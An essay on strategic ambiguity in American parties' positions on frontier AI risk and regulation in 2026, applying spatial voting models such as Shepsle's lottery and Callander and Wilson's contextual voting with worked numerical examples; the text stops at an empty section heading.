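# Strategic ambiguity in political parties' positions on frontier AI risk and regulation

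## What does it mean for a party to be unclear about frontier AI?

Strategic ambiguity means deliberately leaving a political position unclear because a party or candidate expects that being clear would lose them votes, money, unity or freedom of action. In 2026, American politicians had to decide how clear to be about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that train them. At a dinner that May, an Axios columnist asked Ed Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, what his party would do differently on AI, "even just something small," if it won control of Congress. Markey replied that Democrats would hold hearings.

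Axios' *Democrats' AI strategy is MIA* recounted the exchange in August, as part of a complaint that the party had no visible policy on AI. The answer was ordinary, since committees usually hold hearings before they write laws. But it did not tell voters whether a Democratic Congress would leave AI companies alone, audit them or stop them from building more powerful models. Democrats won both chambers in November, so the question is now practical.

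Frontier AI risk means the risk of large-scale harm from these models, including loss of human control, AI-enabled cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill from July 2026, would count a model as "frontier" if its training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving weapons help that is not publicly available, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

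Data centers, which house the computers that train and run AI models, raise separate questions about electricity prices, land and noise. A politician can take a clear position on data centers without taking one on the models they run. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, froze new grid connections for data centers in August 2026, after requests had passed five times the grid's record peak, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Midterms Could Change the Politics of AI* (2026). His decision to freeze connections doesn't show what he thinks about loss of control.

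### What a party could take a position on

At least six kinds of proposal were in circulation in 2026.

- Safety plans and incident reports: a company publishes a plan for handling dangerous capabilities, follows it, and tells the government when something goes wrong. The FRONTIER Act would give developers 72 hours to report a critical incident, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day.
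- Testing before release: government or independent experts probe a model for dangerous abilities before the public can use it. President Trump signed an order in June 2026 that created a voluntary version, as ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* noted.
- Licensing by a federal agency: a company may not release an advanced model until a regulator approves it, roughly as with a new drug.
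- Liability: people whom an AI system harms can sue its maker. The AI LEAD Act, from Democratic senator Dick Durbin and Republican senator Josh Hawley, would do this by classifying AI systems as products.
- A pause in development: companies stop building more advanced systems for a fixed time, or until some condition holds.
- Preemption: a federal law or order overrides state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill.

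Preemption differs from the other issues because it settles who writes the rules but leaves open how strict they are. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, explains that the FRONTIER Act would displace new state rules on auditing, transparency and incident reporting for catastrophic risk, while generally leaving states free to regulate how people deploy and use AI. The bill's sponsors present this as a single national standard in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. A candidate can favor "a national standard" without saying whether they want strict federal rules or mainly want the state ones gone.

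### Four ways of being unclear

Silence means taking no position on an issue. Vague wording, such as "guardrails", gives a general direction but no rule, target or penalty. Mixed messages are incompatible statements from one politician or from different members of the same party. A procedural promise offers hearings, a commission or talks instead of a policy.

Research on European parties describes tactics similar to the first three. Koedam (2021), in *Avoidance, ambiguity, alternation*, studied how party leaders in 14 Western European countries deliberately created uncertainty about where they stood on European integration. The three tactics in the title correspond roughly to silence, vague wording and mixed messages. *Two Faces of Party Ambiguity* distinguishes only between having no position and having inconsistent ones. Neither scheme treats the procedural promise as a separate category,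 but it should be one for frontier AI, where Markey's answer is so easy to give.

Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, gave an example of vague wording on 13 September, a few days after a researcher leaving Anthropic warned publicly that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. ABC News' *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI* (2026) quotes Jeffries calling for "decisive action now" to slow the pace of development. The goal is clear, but Jeffries did not say how to slow companies down, by how much or with what penalty. Jeffries did promise that AI would be a high priority at a caucus meeting that Tuesday.

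Trump's statements over the same autumn are the clearest case of mixed messages from one person. In September he told an audience by phone that "the whole thing is a hoax". He then promised in a speech to the United Nations to encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", as Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reported. In November he told CBS that guardrails were acceptable so long as they did not leave the United States far behind China; Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* reports both this remark and the September one. A politician who changes position once and says so has not been unclear, but Trump never withdrew the earlier remarks, so it is hard for voters to know whether they still apply.

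A party can send mixed messages even when each of its members is consistent. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat and a lead sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, promised in July to protect the public "without slowing the innovation that keeps America competitive". Seven weeks later, Jeffries wanted to slow development down. Most voters choose between parties, so they have to guess which position would prevail.

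The way a party is unclear can also affect what voters learn about it from chatbots. Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, gave three chatbots passages on party positions from the 2025 German and Dutch elections, then removed the key passage, made it vague or added a contradictory one. On the German material, the answers' average score for faithfulness, impartiality and suitable caution fell from 97% with clear evidence to 86% when it was absent, 85% when it was vague and 80% when it was contradictory. The chatbots often read firm positions into vague text, so they may make a vague party seem more definite to some voters than it is. The exact figures deserve little weight because the vague passages were artificial and other AI models did the scoring.

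A conditional commitment is a precise promise to take a named action if a named event occurs, though it can sound unclear. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, came close to one in September with *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which proposes to pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is running and has set clear rules and review processes. Their position changes when an event named in advance happens. The emergency power in the FRONTIER Act also has a trigger, since the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. But "could" leaves the Secretary free to do nothing, so the bill creates a power without committing anyone to use it.

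### Which promises could a voter check?

These cases can be told apart by asking whether a voter could describe, on the day of the statement, an event that would later show the promise broken. If not, the statement commits the party to nothing.

Six statements from 2026 show the range. Three come from Markey, Jeffries and the Sanders–Casar bill. The fourth is Trump's 20 November announcement of "joint guardrails" with the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, reported in KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The other two, both from MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*, are a post by Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona the day after the election and the platform of Abdul El-Sayed, the incoming Democratic senator from Michigan.

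| Speaker | Statement | Could a voter check it? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar | Pause until a regulator has set rules; permanent ban on superintelligence | Yes | Sanders and Casar |
| Ansari | A pause and a superintelligence ban should top the Democratic agenda on "Day 1" | Mostly | MeriTalk |
| El-Sayed | An independent agency with enforcement powers like the Food and Drug Administration's | Partly | MeriTalk |
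| Trump | "Joint guardrails" with Xi | Barely | KJZZ |
| Jeffries | "Decisive action now" to slow development | No | ABC News |
| Markey | Hearings | Yes, but it reveals no policy | Axios |

The top grade needs a qualification because Sanders and Casar cannot pass a law by themselves. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes the bill as unlikely to pass even without Trump's likely opposition. Voters can still check whether its sponsors and cosponsors vote for it. The bill's definition of superintelligence depends on matching human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, which would also leave room for argument about whether a particular model qualifies.

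Ansari named actions and a date, but as a demand on the party, so if nothing happened in January, voters would learn about Democratic leaders and little about Ansari. El-Sayed named an institution, so a vote against creating one would plainly break that commitment, but he set no deadline and didn't say which models the agency would cover. Trump has not announced the content or timetable of the guardrails he promised with Xi, so almost any joint document would fulfill the promise, and there is no date by which failing to produce one would break it.

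Markey's promise to hold hearings shows a weakness in the test. The promise passes because anyone can check whether a committee met, but a voter who saw it kept would still not know what rules Markey wants. A checkable promise is informative only if keeping it settles some question of policy.

### Being unclear without a strategy

These grades don't measure why a party is unclear. Krouwel and Rovny give a strategic explanation in *Blurring the Issue; Transforming Ideology*, arguing that parties present vague or duplicitous positions to deal with issues they find uncomfortable. Blair Levin, a former chief of staff at the Federal Communications Commission, described a version of this for AI in October 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast. He expects an AI market bubble to burst, and thinks a party that had already passed AI legislation could be blamed whatever the cause. In his view, each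 party therefore wants to show concern about AI without being blamed for a crash.

Politicians who are honestly uncertain would say much the same things as those who are deliberately vague. Mark Warner, a Virginia senator and former venture capitalist, told an Axios event in the spring that Congress badly needed people who work in AI to "help us figure it out". That may be true, since the technology changes quickly, few legislators have a technical background, and a confident position on, say, how much computing power should trigger a license requirement could be worse than none.

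A party can also be unclear because it is internally split. Individual members may be quite clear about their views while the party has no position. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026), published a month after the election, reported that Democrats and some Republicans had several bills and drafts in circulation, but there was no clear consensus on which ideas would survive, and lawmakers had not agreed on whether federal rules should preempt state ones. The ambiguity starts to become strategic once leaders choose vague words to hide the split.

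The last explanation is low salience, meaning that the issue weighs little in voters' choices. Working out a detailed position takes staff time and gives opponents something to attack, so a party has little reason to do it if few voters will notice. At the same October event as Levin, Joel Thayer of the Digital Progress Institute, a Washington policy group, said that gas and grocery prices would matter more to most voters than AI policy.

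The four explanations are worth separating because they lead to different predictions. A politician who is honestly uncertain should become clearer as evidence comes in. One who stayed quiet because voters didn't care should speak up when they start to. If the party is split, rank-and-file members should sound more definite than their leaders. A strategic politician should stay vague despite new evidence or voter interest, for as long as a clear position looks politically damaging. There are signs of all four in the United States, sometimes in the same person.

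### Policy as a line

Political scientists usually study these choices with a model that goes back to Anthony Downs in 1957. Parties take positions on a line, and voters pick the party nearest to their favorite policy, called the voter's ideal point. *Party strategies* (Magyar, Wagner and Zur, 2023) treats this as one half of party competition. The other half, which the line leaves out, is valence, meaning qualities such as competence that nearly all voters want.

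Positions on frontier AI can be placed on a line from 0, for no federal duties on companies, to 10, for a permanent ban on superintelligence. The FRONTIER Act might sit near 4, licensing near 7 and a temporary pause near 9. These numbers are illustrative, and preemption does not fit on the line. If a voter's ideal point is v and two candidates take positions a and b, the voter chooses the first candidate when |a − v| is smaller than |b − v|. The midpoint between the candidates, (a + b)/2, therefore divides the electorate.

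Suppose there are five voters, with ideal points at 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9. The median voter, who has half of the others on each side, is at 5. If one candidate stands at 5 and the other at 7, the voters at 2, 4 and 5 are closer to the first candidate, who wins by three votes to two. A rival at 3 would lose the voters at 5, 7 and 9. No position beats 5, so two candidates who care only about winning should both end up there. Moving the voter at 9 to 10 would change nothing, because the result depends on how many voters lie on each side of the median, not how far away they are.

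A clear position is a single point on this line. Silence is consistent with every point, while a word like "guardrails" rules out 0 and perhaps 10 but fits most points between them. A party that sends mixed messages takes two or more positions at once, and a promise of hearings does not commit it to any point. A conditional commitment specifies two points and the event that would move the party from one to the other. Unless a party's position is clear, voters have to guess where it will end up, and whether vagueness helps the party depends on how voters treat that guess.

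## When can a vague position win more votes than a clear one?

Anthony Downs thought that voters' guesses about a vague party's position would help that party. He wrote in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957) that ambiguity "increases the number of voters to whom a party may appeal". *Ambiguity in Election Games* (Aragones and Postlewaite, 1999) starts from this passage. On the 0-to-10 line, "guardrails" could describe a position at 4, where the FRONTIER Act might sit, or at 8, between licensing and a temporary pause. A candidate who says only "guardrails" can hope to please voters near both.

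But a voter at 4 who hears "guardrails" could just as well worry about getting 8. Kenneth Shepsle, in *The Strategy of Ambiguity* (1972), pointed out that Downs had looked only at where voters' ideal points lie. Whether the hope of 4 outweighs the fear of 8 also depends on how fast a voter's satisfaction drops as policy moves away from their ideal point.

### Voting for a lottery

Shepsle treated a vague candidate as a lottery among possible policies, each with its own probability, and a clear candidate as a single certain policy. In his model, each voter chooses the candidate with the smaller average loss.

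Models often assume quadratic loss, in which a voter's loss is the square of the distance between the policy and the voter's ideal point, v. Call the vague candidate's eventual policy X and its average m. Since X − v equals (X − m) + (m − v), squaring gives

(X − v)² = (X − m)² + 2(X − m)(m − v) + (m − v)².

To get the expected loss, average each term over the possible policies. The middle term disappears, because X − m is zero on average. The average of (X − m)² is the variance, which measures how spread out the possible policies are. So

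expected loss = (m − v)² + variance.

A clear candidate's position has no variance. Under quadratic loss, the variance in a vague candidate's position lowers every voter's expected utility by the same amount, wherever the voter stands.

A voter at 5 on a policy scale is choosing between two candidates. One clearly supports licensing, at 7. The other is vague, and voters think positions 4 and 8 are equally likely. The vague candidate's average position is 6, which is closer to the voter than 7. But both possible policies are 2 away from that average, so the variance is 4. If the voter's loss is the squared distance between the policy and 5, the expected loss is 1 + 4 = 5 from the vague candidate and 4 from the clear one, so the voter chooses the clear one.

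The choice changes if loss grows more slowly with distance. The last column of the table adds a candidate who clearly announces 6, the vague candidate's average.

| Loss for a voter at 5 | Clear, at 7 | Vague, 4 or 8 | Clear, at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance squared | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Distance | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Square root of distance | 1.41 | 1.37 | 1 |

The clear candidate, at 7, is certain to be 2 steps from the voter. The vague one is equally likely to be 1 or 3 steps away, which also averages 2. The voter's choice therefore depends on how loss grows with distance. If loss is the square of distance, going from 2 steps to 1 reduces it by 3, while going from 2 to 3 adds 5, so the voter prefers the clear candidate. If loss is the square root of distance, the reduction is 0.41 and the increase is 0.32, so the voter prefers the vague one. If loss equals distance, the two changes are the same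 size and the voter is indifferent.

The quadratic voter dislikes licensing and would find a near-pause much worse. Once a policy is clearly too strict, the square-root voter barely cares how much stricter it gets. That voter finds licensing and a near-pause about equally unwelcome, so the chance of getting 4 is worth taking.

Under all three kinds of loss, the vague candidate would have done better with this voter by announcing 6. That candidate beat a rival at 7 in one row only because 7 is a fairly bad position for a voter at 5.

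### What vagueness costs in votes

The five voters from before stand at 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9. If one candidate is clearly at 6 and the other clearly at 7, the midpoint of 6.5 divides them, and the candidate at 6 wins three votes to two. Now let the candidate at 6 become vague, as 4 or 8. Under quadratic loss the dividing point moves to

(m + c)/2 − variance / (2(c − m)),

where c is the clear rival's position and c is larger than m. That is 6.5 − 2 = 4.5. The voter at 5 defects, and the clear candidate wins three to two.

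The distance between the candidates, c − m, is in the denominator, so vagueness hurts a candidate most when the two are close together. Against a rival at 10, vagueness moves the dividing point only from the midpoint of 8 to 7.5, and the same vague candidate still wins four votes to one. A vague candidate can therefore win among voters who dislike vagueness if the candidate's average position is good enough or the rival's is bad enough.

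### Can a lottery beat the median?

A vague candidate faces a harder test against a clear rival at the median voter's ideal point, which here is 5. A risk-averse voter prefers a certain policy to a gamble with the same average. If most voters are risk-averse, the vague candidate cannot win. Suppose the vague candidate's lottery averages 6. Risk-averse voters like a certain 6 at least as much as the lottery, and the voters at 2, 4 and 5 like 5 better than 6. These three voters therefore prefer 5 to the lottery, and they are a majority. The same argument works for an average on either side of the median. Tolvanen (2024), in *On political ambiguity and anti-median platforms*, credits Shepsle with this result and treats it as the obstacle that any theory of successful vagueness must overcome.

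A vague candidate can beat a clear one when each voter's loss is the square root of their distance from the policy. If the clear candidate is at 5 and the vague one is equally likely to be at 4 or 6, the voter at 5 prefers the clear candidate. The other four voters prefer the vague one, because a policy one step closer to them reduces their loss by more than a policy one step further away increases it. The preference can be tiny (the voter at 2 expects a loss of 1.71 instead of 1.73), but the vague candidate wins four votes to one. In Shepsle's model, as Aragones and Postlewaite summarize it, the vague candidate needs a majority of voters who are risk-seeking about policies near the median.

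Even then the win may not last. A new candidate clearly at 4.25 would beat the lottery, since the voters at 2, 4 and 5 prefer that position. But 5 beats 4.25, with the votes of 5, 7 and 9, and the lottery beats 5, so each of the three positions loses to one of the others. More generally, Peter Fishburn proved in 1972 that if both candidates can choose any lottery, no true lottery can beat every alternative.

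Shepsle got around this by assuming that an incumbent has to be clear while a challenger has to be vague. He had also conjectured that such a challenger would have a strategy that always won, but backed away from this in a footnote. Downs gave the assumption some support in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy* (1957), where he observed that a governing party must act when a decision comes up, whereas the opposition can wait. Something similar happened with AI in 2026, when Trump had to decide whether to sign an order on testing, while Democrats could go into the November elections without a common policy. But Shepsle admitted that the rule was too strict because incumbents can also appear equivocal. A president who calls AI risk a hoax in September and accepts guardrails in November is an example.

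### How well do the assumptions fit AI?

The main weakness of Shepsle's explanation is that it relies on voters being risk-seeking. Callander and Wilson (2008), in *Context-dependent voting and political ambiguity*, cite three studies, published between 1986 and 2007, which found that voters are not risk-seeking and are somewhat risk-averse on average. On that evidence, Shepsle's condition rarely holds. Yet Tomz and Van Houweling (2009) found in experiments that vagueness doesn't repel voters on average, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that all voters penalize it.

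Some voters could be risk-seeking about frontier AI even if they are cautious about taxes. A voter at 9 who thinks that anything much short of a pause will end in disaster may see a transparency law and a licensing agency as equally useless. Offered a clear candidate at 5 or a vague one equally likely to be at 1 or 9, this voter would choose the clear candidate if their loss grows with the square of distance (16 against an expected 32), but the vague one if it grows with the square root (an expected 1.41 against 2). This is a guess about how such voters think, and the older studies cannot settle it because they weren't about AI.

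Shepsle's result also faces what he called the "units problem". The result depends on how a voter's loss grows with distance, but there is no natural measure of the distance between policies. Putting licensing at 7 and something near a pause at 8 was an arbitrary choice. If the voter at 5 thinks the stricter policy belongs at 7.5, the vague candidate's expected loss falls from 5 to 3.625, below the clear candidate's 4, and the vote switches without any change in the voter's attitude to risk. The numbers here can therefore illustrate the mechanism, but they cannot predict how anyone will vote.

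Finally, the lottery has known odds that are the same for every voter. Shepsle explained in a footnote that by "uncertainty" he always meant risk, in the sense of known probabilities. A voter who hears "decisive action now" has no such odds. Voters will probably guess differently, and their guesses may depend on what they want to hear.

### When voters guess differently

Tolvanen builds a theory on this last point. Suppose a candidate rules out the median policy but doesn't reveal which side they are on. Voters believe that their own preferences are correlated with the candidate's, so those on the left think the candidate is probably on the left, and those on the right think the candidate is probably on the right. Together, the two groups can outvote supporters of the median policy.

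Suppose a clear candidate stands at 5 on the AI line, and a vague rival will end up at either 2 or 8. If voters' losses are the squared distance between a candidate's final position and their own, a voter at 2 loses 9 under the clear candidate. Under the vague one, the same voter loses 0 if the candidate ends up at 2 and 36 if the candidate ends up at 8. The voter therefore prefers the vague candidate only if more than 75% sure of the first outcome. A voter at 8 must be just as sure of the second. If losses are plain distance, both voters need to be only more than 50% sure. The vague candidate can therefore win both groups even if no voter likes risk, but the groups must hold beliefs that can't both be right.

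Tolvanen's main example is Donald Trump in 2016. Close to 20% of polled voters thought he held liberal views, about double the share for earlier Republican nominees going back at least to George H. W. Bush. Fewer than half called him conservative or extremely conservative, but 68% did by 2020, after a term in office. These figures fit the theory, though they can't show that vagueness caused the misperception or won votes. Tolvanen also describes the Austrian Freedom Party (FPÖ), which won almost 27% of the vote in 1999 by stressing immigration and then had to take positions on economic policy in government. Its vote fell to 10% in 2002.

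The theory applies only if voters see the candidate as someone like them. That is plausible for an outsider with few known views, but less so for a senator whose votes on AI are on record. *Targeted Advertising in Elections* (Titova, 2025) shows that a candidate might get a similar effect by privately sending each side a different message, but this is not public vagueness.

### Talking about something else

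In 1976, Benjamin Page proposed an explanation that doesn't use lotteries. Candidates have limited airtime and voters have limited attention. A clear stand on a divisive issue pleases some voters and annoys others, whereas almost nobody objects to peace, prosperity or honest government. So candidates emphasize the popular themes and say too little about divisive issues for voters to learn their positions. Callander and Wilson describe this as using ambiguity to shift voters' attention from policy to the candidates' other qualities.

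A made-up example shows how a candidate could gain support by talking less about AI, regardless of voters' attitudes to risk. Suppose that 60% of voters rate the candidate's AI policy at −2 and the other 40% rate it at +4, while everyone rates the candidate's honesty at +1. Voters' overall opinion is the average of the two ratings, weighted by how much the campaign talks about each. If the campaign spends half its time on AI, the larger group's overall opinion is −0.5 and the smaller group's is 2.5, so only 40% of voters view the candidate positively. If it spends a tenth of its time on AI, the two groups' opinions are 0.7 and 1.3, so all voters view the candidate positively.

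Page's account fits silence better than it fits vague wording. It also fits a candidate who answers a question about AI by promising lower electricity bills. The promise concerns data centers and does not address frontier AI risk, but it uses up the time for the question.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that candidates control what voters think about. A rival whose AI position is popular has a strong reason to keep raising the subject, and journalists can ask about it. A serious AI accident would make voters give the issue more weight even if no campaign mentioned it. In the example, the candidate's strategy fails with the majority once AI makes up more than a third of what voters think about.

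### Voters who mainly want their first choice

Aragones and Postlewaite also treat a vague position as a lottery, but they don't assume the options lie on a line. In their example, a country is choosing its capital from three cities of equal size. People want their own city and are almost indifferent between the other two. If one candidate commits to a city, the other can win two-thirds of the vote by ruling that city out and staying undecided between the remaining two, because people in both of those cities then have some hope of getting their first choice. Voters don't need to be risk-seeking in the usual sense for this to work, because risk aversion is defined by comparing a gamble with its average outcome, and a choice between cities has no average.

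Some questions about AI have the same shape. Suppose that the choice is who should enforce the rules, and that

- 35% of voters want a new federal agency, with the Commerce Department as their second choice;
- 40% want the states, again with the Commerce Department second;
- 25% want the Commerce Department.

In head-to-head votes, the Commerce Department would beat the agency by 65 to 35 and the states by 60 to 40. Suppose one candidate commits to the Commerce Department, while the other rules it out and leaves voters thinking that the agency and the states are equally likely. Each voter's first choice is worth 1, the second x and the last 0. The voters who don't put the Commerce Department first all rank it second, so the committed candidate is worth x to them and the vague one is worth ½. If x is below ½, the vague candidate wins 75% of the vote. If x is above ½, everyone prefers the committed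 candidate.

The two groups don't need to feel equally strongly. If the agency supporters value the Commerce Department at x and the states' supporters value it at y, the vague candidate has to give the agency a probability above x and the states a probability above y. This is possible whenever x + y is less than 1. If the values are 0.7 for agency supporters and 0.2 for states' supporters, a 75% chance of an agency and a 25% chance of the states would satisfy both groups.

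The model is more convincing for questions of who enforces the rules than for how strict they should be. Strictness can be placed on a line, and Aragones and Postlewaite acknowledge that on a line, an x below ½ simply means that voters are risk-seeking, which brings back the problem with Shepsle's explanation. Preemption is a better candidate for their mechanism because positions on it don't fit on that line.

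The model also limits what a candidate can make voters believe. Each candidate has a favorite policy, and voters always assign it at least some minimum probability because they can see the candidate's record and allies. Without such limits, the circular problem returns and there is no stable outcome. After September 2026, for example, Sanders could hardly have persuaded anyone that he was undecided about a pause. Most politicians have much shorter records on frontier AI than on taxes or abortion, so under this model they would have unusually wide scope for vagueness. If candidates are unsure how strongly voters feel, both have an incentive in the model to be as vague as their records allow.

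Vagueness has less room to win votes as the number of parties grows. With enough parties, a vague one can always gain by adopting the first choice of a group that no other party has clearly promised to satisfy. If the smallest group is 10% of voters, 11 parties are enough to eliminate vagueness. Few countries have that many serious parties, and the result depends on the model's assumptions about voting. In *Strategic Ambiguity of Party Positions in Multi-Party Competition*, Bräuninger and Giger (2018) use a model in which votes depend partly on chance, and argue that parties still have reasons to blur their positions when vagueness attracts different groups.

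### Judging candidates against each other

Callander and Wilson keep the line and keep voters risk-averse. Instead they change how voters compare candidates. In their model a voter gives each candidate a direct score, which is the familiar squared distance, and a contextual score, which depends on the opponent:

contextual score = opponent's distance / (opponent's distance + candidate's distance) − ½.

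A candidate who is half as far from the voter as the opponent gets a contextual score of ⅔ − ½, or about 0.17, and the opponent gets −0.17. A given gap matters more when the candidates are close to the voter, so the difference between 1 and 2 steps away affects the score much more than the difference between 99 and 100. A weight, δ, determines how much the contextual score counts. The score is based on research on shopping, where people often judge a product by what is next to it on the shelf.

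This last feature favors vagueness. Suppose again that the clear candidate is at 5 and the vague rival is at 4 or 6, with a voter at 2, who is 3 steps from the clear candidate. If the rival turns out to be at 4, the rival's contextual score is 3/5 − ½ = 0.10. If the rival is at 6, the score is 3/7 − ½ = −0.07. The average is slightly positive, even though the rival's two possible positions are evenly spaced around the clear candidate. The average is the same for a voter at 8, so the vague candidate gains with voters on both sides.

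For a voter to switch to the vague candidate, the bonus has to outweigh the variance penalty. On Callander and Wilson's scale, where the two parties' core supporters stand at −1 and 1, the penalty for this lottery is 0.04, and the voter at 2 switches once δ exceeds 1.4. Very extreme voters don't switch, because the two candidates look alike from far enough away and only the penalty remains.

When both candidates can be vague, the outcome depends on δ. Below about 0.39, both take clear positions. Between about 0.41 and 3.96, both are vague, each leaving open two policies, one at the median and one toward its own supporters. Outside these ranges there is no stable outcome. With δ at 0.5, on the 0-to-10 line, one party would stand for 5 or 8.3 and the other for 5 or 1.7. If vagueness were impossible, they would stand at 6.8 and 3.2. The median voter's average loss is 75% higher when both are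 vague. Voters in this model create the demand for vagueness but would be better off without it. In Aragones and Postlewaite's model, by contrast, a majority would vote against banning vagueness whenever a vague candidate defeats the clear majority choice.

A party whose position could be either 5 or 8.3 looks a little like the Democrats in 2026, with Trahan sponsoring a transparency bill and Ansari demanding a pause. But the party would look the same if the two members simply disagreed.

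The model also depends on candidates caring about policy. If they only want to win, one of them can copy the other's vague platform, move one of its policies slightly toward the median and gain votes, so no vague platform is stable. The evidence for contextual scoring comes largely from consumer choice. In a companion study, Callander and Wilson found that context affected voting and turnout, but only for clear candidates. They didn't estimate δ, so the paper shows that risk-averse voters could reward vagueness, but not how many do.

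### Which parties are vague in practice?

The theories differ on which parties will be vague. In Shepsle's, challengers are vague, in Tolvanen's, candidates away from the center who face a known centrist are, and in Callander and Wilson's, both sides are at once. *Ideological Ambiguity and Political Spectrum* (Galindo-Silva, 2024) compared 202 European parties using surveys from 2017 and 2019 in which experts rated how blurry each party's position was from 0 to 10. The experts rated centrist parties as blurrier than those at either end of the spectrum on both economic and social questions.

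Galindo-Silva argues that risk-averse voters see centrist parties as safer, which leaves those parties more room to be vague. The variance formula leads to a similar conclusion. Against a clear rival at 7, a party whose average position is 5 can have a variance of up to 4 before it loses a voter at 5 with quadratic loss, while a party averaging 6 can have a variance of only 3.

The pattern may be partly an illusion, since experts who can't work out where a party stands may put it in the middle. Galindo-Silva tried to correct for this by using parties' positions in earlier surveys to predict their later ones, but that helps less if experts were just as confused in the earlier surveys. The study doesn't directly contradict Tolvanen, because the surveys measured parties' general positions and not how they responded to a particular opponent.

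## What can a candidate gain from vagueness when voters dislike it?

If most voters are risk-averse, a vague candidate loses to a clear rival who stands at the median voter's ideal point. This result assumes that the rival knows where the median voter is, both candidates care only about winning, all voters hear the same message, and the best policy on election day remains the best one afterwards. Politicians dealing with frontier AI can't count on any of these assumptions holding. Several models drop one or more of them, and in each, candidates can gain from vagueness even though voters dislike uncertainty about policy.

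### Not knowing where the median voter is

Glazer (1990), in *The Strategy of Candidate Ambiguity*, modeled two candidates who are unsure what the median voter wants, so each risks announcing an unpopular position. In equilibrium, where neither candidate could do better by changing strategy alone, both may prefer to stay vague.

In Galindo-Silva's numerical example, two parties decide whether to state a position, and a party that states one must choose it without knowing the median voter's ideal point. The position has five equally likely outcomes: it matches that point, misses by 1 step to the left or right, or misses by k steps to the left or right. The median voter, who has quadratic loss, then picks a party. The voter can see how far off a stated position is, but assumes that the eventual policy of a party without one has the same five possibilities, which gives an expected loss of 2(1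 + k²)/5.

With k at 1.2, the vague party's expected loss is 0.98. A rival with a stated position wins only if it hits the ideal point exactly, which happens one time in five. The vague party therefore wins 80% of the time, and two identical parties both stay vague. With k at 2, the expected loss is 2. A stated position then also wins when it misses by 1, so it wins three times in five, and both parties state positions. Parties switch from vagueness to stated positions when k² passes 3/2.

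So for vagueness to help, parties must be unsure about voters, and voters must believe that a vague party won't do anything drastic. A party whose "guardrails" could only mean incident reports or audits might meet the second condition, but one with members who want to ban superintelligence might not. Galindo-Silva adds a second party that could adopt a more extreme policy than the first if it stayed vague. When k is small, the centrist party stays vague and the extreme one, which can win only by matching the ideal point, states a position.

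Glazer also found that a candidate has more incentive to be vague if announcing a position helps the rival work out what voters want. A candidate who has paid for good polling would then reveal some of its findings by taking a position.

*Informational Party Primaries and Strategic Ambiguity* (Meirowitz, 2005) gives candidates another reason to stay vague at first. They enter a primary without knowing voters' preferences, and the results reveal something about those preferences before the general election. A candidate who commits before the primary may later face an opponent who has seen the results and chosen a better position. Staying vague therefore has option value, the value of putting off a choice until more is known. Meirowitz also points out, in *Keeping the other candidate guessing* (2005), that a candidate who commits at the same time as a rival may regret it on seeing the rival's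 position.

Both models suit an issue like AI, where opinion is new and a single accident could shift it. But a primary reveals little about voters' views on AI, because people vote on many issues at once, and candidates who can afford polls don't have to wait for a primary to learn those views. Meirowitz's model also explains vagueness only until candidates have that information, so a nominee who is still vague in October must have another reason.

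### Hiding a preference

Politicians may know what voters want and have different wishes of their own. Alesina and Cukierman (1987), in *The Politics of Ambiguity*, studied an incumbent party that cares about both policy and office. Voters know what the challenger wants, but are unsure about the incumbent. The game lasts two terms:

1. The incumbent decides how loosely its policies will be tied to their visible results.
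2. It learns its own current preference and sets a policy.
3. Voters see the results but not the policy itself, and then vote.
4. The winner does whatever it likes, since there is no further election.

The incumbent governs more moderately in the first term than it would like, to look moderate at the election. This is worthwhile because noise keeps voters from inferring its preference exactly from the results. Without noise, the party would simply follow its preference. But if voters know that the party has become keener on staying in office, they expect it to moderate more and allow for that, so the extra moderation doesn't improve its chances.

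A voluntary testing scheme like the one President Trump set up in June 2026 might have this kind of noise. If companies start testing their models more carefully, voters can't easily tell how much the government contributed or how strict it would like to be. Trump himself fits the model poorly because he can't run again, and Alesina and Cukierman give a second-term American president as an example of a politician who may no longer have a reason to hold back. The Republican Party still has a reason to hold back because it will want to keep the White House.

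The result holds for mildly risk-averse voters, but Alesina and Cukierman prove it only for some values of the model's other quantities. An incumbent that cares only about winning should choose no noise if voters are risk-averse. Noise also reduces the party's control over results. A party that blurs only its statements keeps that control, so it has a stronger incentive to be unclear.

Silence is harder to explain as concealment, because a fully rational voter should suspect that a candidate who says nothing is hiding an unpopular view. *Are Voters Cursed When Politicians Conceal Policy Preferences?* (Szembrot 2017) examines whether voters draw that conclusion. In game theory, "cursed" people are those who don't draw such conclusions from what others do.

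### Keeping donors and voters happy

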